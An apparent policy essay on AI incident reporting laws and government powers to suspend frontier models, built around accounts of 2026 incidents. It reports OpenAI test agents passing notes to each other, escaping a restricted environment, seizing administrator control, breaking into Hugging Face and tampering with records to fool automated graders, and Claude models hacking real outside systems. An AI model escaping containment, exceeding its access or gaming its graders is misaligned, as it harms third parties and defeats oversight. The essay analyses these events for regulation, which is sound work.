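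Overlapping reporting duties would burden a company that is still trying to contain an incident. SB 53 sensibly lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with the federal rule instead.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A later technical report by OpenAI shows that the warning signs began two months earlier.

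OpenAI was training and testing the models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to restrict their internet access. Some tasks depended on files that the agents couldn't reach. On May 12 one agent left a note in an internal software service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the notes and started posting their own. By May 26 agents had found an unauthorized route to the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

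On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on July 4. On July 5, responders discovered the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. OpenAI then rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The incident response leaders still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, agents were back on the internet.

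Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to their test. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on July 16. The company had already contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

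OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19. On July 20 its staff found evidence linking the company's agents to the break-in and informed Hugging Face, and on July 21 the company told the public. It reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. However, it found and stopped one more version on July 29.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. At OpenAI, about 54 days passed between the first forbidden internet access that a team noticed and the alert that led to the discovery. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said correctly that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the alert came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its role within a day of finding the link, since it probably had no legal duty to.

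### What each regime would have required

Of the American laws and bills, only SB 53 was in force. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Nobody was injured, so only the deception trigger could have applied. Arnold and Llerena considered in July whether it did, and found each part of the trigger uncertain. The models had bypassed restrictions, but it wasn't clear that they had tried to hide this. The test was designed to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. A material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to show, because the incident caused limited financial damage.

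Stronger evidence of deception came later, when OpenAI reported that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records to fool automated graders, although it found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. So in July and August, officials had to judge whether a report was due without facts that a good report would have contained.

Even if the incident had qualified, SB 53 would have required only a brief report, with less detail than OpenAI's public statements already gave. The report would have been due by August 4, 15 days after OpenAI found the link. It would have had to state the incident's date, why it qualified and whether it involved internal use, and include a "short and plain" description.

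The table below gives the deadlines that would have followed each discovery if the two federal bills had been law and their vaguer terms had covered these events. It also gives the Code's deadlines. OpenAI has signed the Code, but it is uncertain whether the Code covers a research model kept off the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI staff had learned | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | EU Code |
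|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent had reached the internet without permission | May 29 | June 2 | Probably no duty |
| June 27 | Agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network | June 30 | July 4 | Probably no duty |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the service | July 8 | July 12 | July 10, if this counts as a serious breach |
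| July 20 | Agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | July 23 | July 27 | July 25 |

If "loss of control" is read broadly, the FRONTIER Act would have required three reports before the break-in began on July 11. But the bill doesn't define the term, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the company never lost control in May or June because it could have stopped the tests at any time. Congress could settle this by defining the term to include any case in which a model gains access to a system without its developer's permission.

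The deadlines also depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The on-call staff knew about the agents' activity on June 27, while the responsible leaders still didn't grasp its importance on July 6. A law should count what the people who respond to alerts know as the company's knowledge, because otherwise a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

An early report would have helped only if an official had acted on it. The Under Secretary would have to review each report, but the bill doesn't specify what happens next, and it allows emergency orders only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A capable official who read a report on July 8 could at least have called OpenAI to ask why it had restarted the tests the day before.

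The American laws and bills also don't clearly require a developer to notify the victim. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence. A duty to notify victims within 24 hours would add almost no burden for a responsible company, and would matter most for a company that would otherwise spend a month consulting its lawyers first.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the bill required developers to report a critical failure of their controls within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. But the failure also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that the incident qualified.

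OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request is reasonable, even though a company that has already disclosed its worst incident has a commercial interest in making its competitors disclose theirs.

### Anthropic's four disclosures

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

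Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which makes SB 53's deception trigger hard to apply. None of the cases is known to have injured anyone.

They would also be hard to classify under the federal bills. Anthropic's models were doing roughly what their instructions asked, but to the wrong targets. A company could say that it had made a configuration error and never lost control. The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes some behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, and a developer might argue that a hacking test is meant to elicit hacking.

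A simpler rule would require companies to report any unauthorized access by a model to someone else's system. This would cover both companies' incidents without anyone having to decide what a model intended. Anthropic's proposal for loss of control would not have required the company to report any of the four incidents, because it applies only when someone is killed or injured.

### Keeping the number of reports manageable

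The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Overreporting is a fair concern. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a model's attempts to circumvent safeguards, however minor. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a week and an agent tried to get around a restriction in 1 of every 10,000, the developer would have to file 100 reports a week, and officials could easily miss a serious one.

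Arnold and Llerena would focus reporting on the information most likely to change what officials believe about the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. For many incidents, they would accept a brief notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the problem. They also suggest periodic reports and would let companies combine and anonymize some information.

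A workable rule might require developers to report within 72 hours whenever a model gained unauthorized access to a real system, and to submit a monthly count of blocked attempts with a few examples. The count would need some outside checking. If officials simply treated a high number as a sign of bad safety, developers would have a reason to monitor less closely or train their models to hide such attempts.

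### What a report can leave out

The FRONTIER Act requires an incident report to contain little more than the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A report on the Hugging Face break-in could have met this minimum without mentioning what happened in May or June. The Commerce Department could require more by regulation, but the bill doesn't appear to let it subpoena documents or witnesses.

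OpenAI's first public statement also left out those earlier signs. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that OpenAI didn't say in the statement what data the agents had accessed or how long they had access before anyone detected them. When outsiders pressed for details, the company promised a technical report but, according to Fortune (2026), gave no date for it.

The eventual report was detailed and often candid. It acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But it focused on technical lessons, while OpenAI continued a separate review of how the company handles such incidents.

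OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, access to study the models' behavior. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Under that agreement, they could do little to find out why the on-call staff let the June test continue, or whether anyone had questioned the restart on July 7. Other companies could probably learn the most from those decisions.

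Members of Congress have requested records with little success. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation, which may get further. But prosecutors mainly look for violations of the law, and a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to volunteer as little information as possible.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require more informative reports and provide stronger investigative powers. Developers would have to report any known causes, including safeguard failures, and update their reports. Commerce could subpoena documents and testimony to check whether a company had met its reporting duty, and could probably use this power to find out whether a company had concealed the May warnings. It is less clear whether Commerce could investigate how competently the company responded, because the subpoena power covers compliance with the reporting law.

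### Lessons from accident boards

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, so its investigators can criticize the agency that writes aviation rules. They can enter a crash site, seize and test wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas.

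The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts but keeps their lawyers out of the investigation. It then publishes its view of the probable cause and recommends changes. Plaintiffs can't use the board's reports as evidence in damages suits, although they can use many of the underlying facts. The board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Transportation Department must answer those addressed to it within 90 days.

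An AI board could work in much the same way. OpenAI's engineers would have to explain systems that nobody else understands, and investigators with access to the original logs would check their account. The board would also need a regulator that could act on its findings. California currently has no agency with clear authority under SB 53 to make a company rebuild a test environment that the board found unsafe.

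The federal government has tried a similar body for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order, with members from government and industry. The board couldn't issue subpoenas, but it produced a strong report in 2024 on how Chinese hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

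That investigation shows the value of follow-up questions. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got a crucial key, then learned that it had no evidence for part of that explanation. The company corrected its statement months later, after repeated questions from the board.

In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A board created by Congress would have been much harder to close. An AI board also needs subpoena power, because without it a developer worried about how an investigation will go can decline to cooperate.

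The best objection to a new board is that it might have little to do. The NTSB handles more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, while the public knows of perhaps a dozen comparable AI incidents in 2026. Congress could start with a small permanent staff, possibly inside an existing agency, and let it call on outside experts. Those experts should not currently work for a frontier developer.

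### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

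The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a confidential program for pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the program since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within 10 days, but this doesn't apply to crimes or accidents.

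AI developers could share near misses in the same way. If OpenAI had circulated a warning in June about agents cooperating to escape a test, other developers might have checked their own test environments before July. But removing names would protect developers less than it protects pilots, because readers could often guess which of five or six companies had filed a report.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a developer to report a near miss if a serious incident was reasonably likely but didn't happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, a developer would have to report a case in which its model gave someone complete instructions for making a pathogen and the plan failed only because that person lacked laboratory skills. This requirement wouldn't cover a case in which the developer's last filter blocked the instructions after every other safeguard had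 failed, although other developers would learn a lot from it.

The bill also protects developers that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence in court against the developer that filed it. Governments couldn't use the information to "regulate" the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to prevent a danger or enforce the reporting law itself. Victims could still sue using evidence they obtained independently.

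Some protection is worthwhile, but the ban on using reports to regulate goes too far. If a report showed that a company's test environment had leaked three times, the company could argue that ordering a permanent redesign was regulation rather than an emergency response. The FAA's voluntary disclosure program for airlines is a better model. Under it, an airline can avoid a civil penalty for a violation that it promptly reports, stops and fixes. An AI law could likewise protect a company only if it fixes the problems it reports.

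Protection for the company also doesn't protect an engineer who reports a problem over a manager's objections, which requires separate rules on retaliation.

### Response plans and exercises

OpenAI's last alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and its responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets, such as internal keys and credentials, from one of the company's own systems. The incident shows how much damage fast agents can do while people work out what is happening, even though the response wasn't especially slow for a Sunday.

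OpenAI says it is developing a plan that sets severity levels for escalation, names teams for each kind of incident, and makes clear who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. The rule on restarts addresses an obvious mistake from July, when tests resumed a day after the company had repaired the service. OpenAI has since been more cautious in at least one case, pausing some internal work on Astra in August until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026).

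Legislators could require these elements in every large developer's framework. They should also require an up-to-date inventory of model copies, since OpenAI found the last version nine days after it had linked its agents to the break-in. If a test leads to a serious incident, someone outside the team running it should have to approve restarting it.

A written plan is weak evidence that a company can carry it out. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring nuclear plants to rehearse their emergency plans with local authorities, and plants now hold full exercises every two years. An AI regulator could choose a model without warning and time how long its developer takes to find and stop every running copy. It could also test whether the developer can reach the right government office on a holiday weekend.

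The federal government has made a modest start. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two AI incident exercises with companies in 2024 and published a voluntary guide to sharing information in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to federal incident response plans. The Secure AI Development Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, aims to improve how AI security and safety incidents are tracked and processed, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

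Potential victims also need to prepare before an attack. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. OpenAI later accepted the company into its vetted access program. Developers should approve likely victims, such as software repositories and cloud providers, for such access in advance, because an application could take a week and a victim needs help while the attack is under way.

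## Authority to block or stop a model

OpenAI voluntarily shut down its research models after the Hugging Face break-in. No American frontier AI law would have let an official order it to do so. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, but the department used export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands.

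### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, the US government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

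Officials feared that attackers could jailbreak the models. Anthropic said the government had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published the order or its reasons, so outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account.

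Two weeks later, Commerce let a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

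The order may therefore have made the models safer, but its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was already considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The order rested partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it also barred Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

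Officials who believe a model is dangerous will probably use whatever law is available. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department may have no alternative to secret, one-off directives unless the government considers broader safety rules. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and open process.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until a regulator approves it. The United States already treats airliners and drugs this way. The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, and certification usually takes five to nine years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials of a new drug and then typically spends six to ten months reviewing the results.

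Requiring approval before release can prevent irreversible harm. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker's safety data was poor. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

Patients can also die waiting for a good drug. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat argued in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019) that regulators should accept different risks for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the FDA should accept roughly ten times its usual chance of approving an ineffective drug.

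A ten-month review would suit AI poorly. The length of the tasks that models can complete grows nearly sevenfold in ten months at the pace METR has measured. A downloadable model with similar abilities would probably appear during the review, so the regulator might hold back an American model with strong safeguards while the public used a Chinese one with none. Developers also update their models every few weeks, and the regulator would have to decide which updates needed a new license.

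Approval also protects people only if the regulator understands the product. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and its staff did not understand how strongly new software could push the plane's nose down. The first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people, came in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the plane keep flying until after the second crash in March 2019. A regulator therefore needs the power to stop a product it has already approved, and enough independence to use that power early.

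No American law requires approval for frontier models. The White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that its testing program does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give foreigners access to its models.

OpenAI's position has also changed. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licenses when necessary. Under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, a developer could release a model against the advice of CAISI, the government's testing center, but would have to publish the center's findings and explain how it responded. Khan compares this to a government red team with a disclosure requirement. She sees some value in not putting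 a single government censor between a company and the public, but points out that disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that an evaluator warned against.

The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from running unevaluated frontier models on government systems. This would give developers a commercial reason to have their models evaluated, but the rule would not require any particular result.

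The FDA's rule for starting human trials is a better template for AI law than its rule for selling drugs. A company sends the agency its plans and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. An AI law could give the government 30 days to examine the most capable models, then let the developer release them unless officials identified a specific, serious danger. Useful models would rarely wait longer than a month, and officials would still have a chance to stop a release they could not reverse.

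### Bans that last until a developer corrects a violation

Anthropic offers legislators several enforcement options that would let developers release models without approval but let an agency act after a violation. Four violations would count:

1. The developer has not completed and published its required risk reports, independent evaluations or system cards, which describe new models.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
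3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

If a developer gives its evaluator only two days with a model and then releases it, the agency could block the developer's next model until someone has properly evaluated the first one. A company planning a launch next month would probably care more about such a block than about a fine. But the first model would normally stay available in the meantime without a proper evaluation.

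Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency's discretion. Officials would have to treat equally capable models the same way, and developers could get expedited court review. The agency might also have to rely on the four violations instead of its own assessment of the risk. This limit seems too strict. If government scientists used classified information to show that a model could help make a pathogen, and the hired evaluator had missed it, the agency would have to challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access. It should be able to present its own evidence, at least to a judge.

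The European Commission already has a broader power under the AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the developer to add safeguards if it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

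Before making such a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. The developer therefore has a chance to fix its safeguards before losing access to the European market. But the Commission can only remove a model from that market, so the developer could keep running it elsewhere.

### Court orders

Another of Anthropic's options would require the agency to sue before it could impose a remedy. A judge who doesn't answer to the administration would then examine the evidence and hear from the developer.

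A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency can do so before hearing from the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, which gives both sides time to prepare for a fuller hearing. Technical expertise is a harder problem than speed, because few judges can tell whether a jailbreak is trivial or gives access to most of a model's dangerous abilities. A court could appoint its own technical expert, but would have to find one who didn't work for a developer.

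Anthropic suggests allowing provisional restrictions when catastrophic risk is imminent, with the restrictions ending after a set period unless a court upholds them. If Congress had passed such a law before June, Commerce could have acted against Fable the same evening, but would then have had to show a judge what the jailbreak could do. That requirement would be one of the best protections against mistaken or politically motivated orders.

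### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills introduced on July 23, 2026, would let a federal official order a shutdown without going to court first. One is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the US House by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop.

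These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off access for everyone or for particular users. SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. Such steps matter because a hospital or power company may depend on a model by the time officials want to stop it.

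The department could issue an order after a "covered incident", which includes a model's interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. So officials could not use the power merely because tests showed that a model could help a terrorist. The definition of loss of control is much looser and covers a model that pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which could describe an ordinary software fault. The bill limits the department to a proportionate response, so a minor fault should not lead to a shutdown.

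The "AI Kill Switch" bill excludes incidents that happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing". *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the summer's hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so the company could have argued that the bill did not apply. Congress should limit the exception to tests that stay inside their intended environment.

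A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime unless the court suspended it. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any incident. Under section 8 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would extend to development and internal use, so it would apply to a research model that its developer never planned to sell.

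An order could be narrow. The Secretary might let hospitals keep using a model while blocking its hacking abilities, or allow access only while a particular filter was running. If corrective action could remove the danger, the order would have to describe that action.

The process could begin with an IVO, the licensed outside assessor of a very large developer. Suppose an IVO concludes on June 1 that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that a catastrophic risk is imminent:

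| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 4 | The IVO must have referred the matter to the Secretary, within 72 hours |
| June 5 | The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it |
| June 15 | The developer's 10 days to request a hearing end |
| July 15 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided, within 30 days of a request made on June 15 |
| July 20 | The provisional order expires after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
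| October 18 | A final order issued on July 20 expires after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary could act without a referral against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. Each renewal of a final order could last up to 90 days and would require a new finding based on current facts.

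The developer has a good reason to request a hearing immediately. A provisional order expires seven days after the Secretary decides the case, even if 45 days have not passed. If the developer applied on June 5 and lost on June 20, the Secretary would have to issue a final order by June 27. If the Secretary never reached a decision, the provisional order would expire on July 20 and no final order could replace it. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, so a disorganized department could lose its power over a model that was still dangerous.

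At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", and the hearing officer could be someone the Secretary had chosen. The bill also loosely defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A Secretary could therefore argue that a risk was "present" even if the disaster might be years away. Congress should require evidence that serious harm could occur before ordinary regulation could prevent it.

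Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final order, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary withdrew a provisional order after 40 days, apparently no court could ever decide whether it had been lawful. The June order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

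A court could hear the case within a week while leaving the order in place. This would protect the public just as well as delaying review, which is meant to address the risk that a judge might let a dangerous model restart before the government had assembled its evidence. A developer also would not have to keep its main product offline for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

### Derived models, penalties and other federal powers

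Unless it specified otherwise, an emergency order would also cover any model made by modifying the original model's weights and any model later trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a new version. The order would not automatically cover a smaller model that the developer had distilled before it was issued, but the Secretary could name that model.

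The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew about the order and helped to break it. A cloud provider that knowingly kept a banned model running for the developer would probably be liable.

The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer paying the fine to shutting down its best model. The criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The attorney general could also get an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

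Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other federal action taken substantially for that reason. This rule might have prevented the June order, but Commerce could have cited concern about foreign military intelligence services instead of an imminent catastrophe. The clause would work better if it also covered restrictions based on a model's dangerous abilities, whatever legal label officials used.

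The clause could also weaken the AI Kill Switch Act. Because that Act does not refer to section 8, if Congress passed both bills as written, Homeland Security could respond to an incident that had already happened but could not act on the ground that a catastrophe was imminent.

### Bans on a class of systems

A legislature could also prohibit a type of AI before anyone builds it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. It also reports that Casar has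 since prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, for the next Congress.

A ban makes the most sense if nobody knows how to control the banned system and a single failure could be permanent. No amount of testing or monitoring would then justify building it. But a law has to identify the system before it exists, and the abilities that lead to a dangerous model may also be useful. A ban on AI that builds better AI raises this problem immediately, since AI already writes much of the leading developers' code. Without a clear line between helping researchers and replacing them, a developer couldn't tell when it had broken the law. A ban in one country would leave foreign developers free to continue, so its supporters also need an international agreement.

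On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more flexible approach in which leading developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

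OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and developers can track it throughout training.

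Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became far more dangerous.

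Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports that even fairly small models beat people at predicting the next token. Those models were far below human ability at most jobs. A limit based on several tests of hacking, biology and automated research would be harder to game, though someone would have to keep replacing the tests as models mastered them.

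An agreement between companies would also not bind a company that left it, and competitors who jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress for legal certainty that developers can cooperate on safety. Its examples are sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices, and they don't include limits on capability. Congress would probably need to authorize such limits explicitly, and could then impose them on companies that didn't sign the agreement.

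| Law or proposal | When government could act | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Evaluates before release but can't block it | Developer | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's options | After one of four violations | Agency or court | Company proposal |
| EU AI Act | While a model is on the EU market | European Commission | Law; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
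| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | When a catastrophic risk is imminent, including during development | Secretary of Commerce | Bill, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before anyone builds a banned system | Congress, through the ban itself | Bill, not law |
| OpenAI's capability limits | No government role required | Participating developers | Company proposal |

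### The cost of stopping the wrong model

If a model is worth $10 billion a year to society, suspending it for 45 days would cost about $1.2 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in harm by more than about 1 in 800. Officials can therefore be justified in stopping a model that is very probably harmless.

This reasoning supports short suspensions much better than long ones. A year's suspension would cost $10 billion and, to be justified, would have to lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 100. Suspensions can also do harm that is hard to express in dollars. While Mythos was offline in June, attackers could keep looking for software flaws with other tools, but the defenders using Mythos lost one of their best ways to find those flaws first.

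Officials may also make mistakes because they don't understand the technology. If Anthropic's account is right, Commerce shut down a model over abilities that competitors' models already offered. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published assessment methods, so a department that never published any would never have to write an assessment. Congress should set a deadline for publishing the methods and require CAISI's scientists to give a written opinion on every order, even if the Secretary can overrule them.

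### Political misuse

The June order followed a dispute that made the government's motives easier to doubt. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. There is no public proof of this, and Mayer Brown notes that another developer limited the launch of its new models at the government's request on June 26. But even honest officials can't easily show that a secret order was fair.

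A government can also put pressure on a company without issuing an order. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will. China goes further, requiring many public AI services to pass a security assessment and developers to uphold "core socialist values".

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to send every emergency order to Congress within three days and to publish final orders. It would not require the department to publish provisional orders. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security and must consult them, but does not have to follow their advice. Anthropic's rule that officials must treat equally capable models equally would be a useful addition. Under that rule, if Commerce suspended one company's model over a jailbreak that also worked on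 a competitor's, it would have to explain why it treated the two models differently.

Denying the government any such power would not prevent misuse either. The June order happened without a law designed for stopping AI models, so Anthropic had fewer protections than any proposal in the table would have given it.

### Free speech

American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop speech in advance. Some have held that the First Amendment protects computer code, but courts have not settled whether it protects a model's weights or output. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

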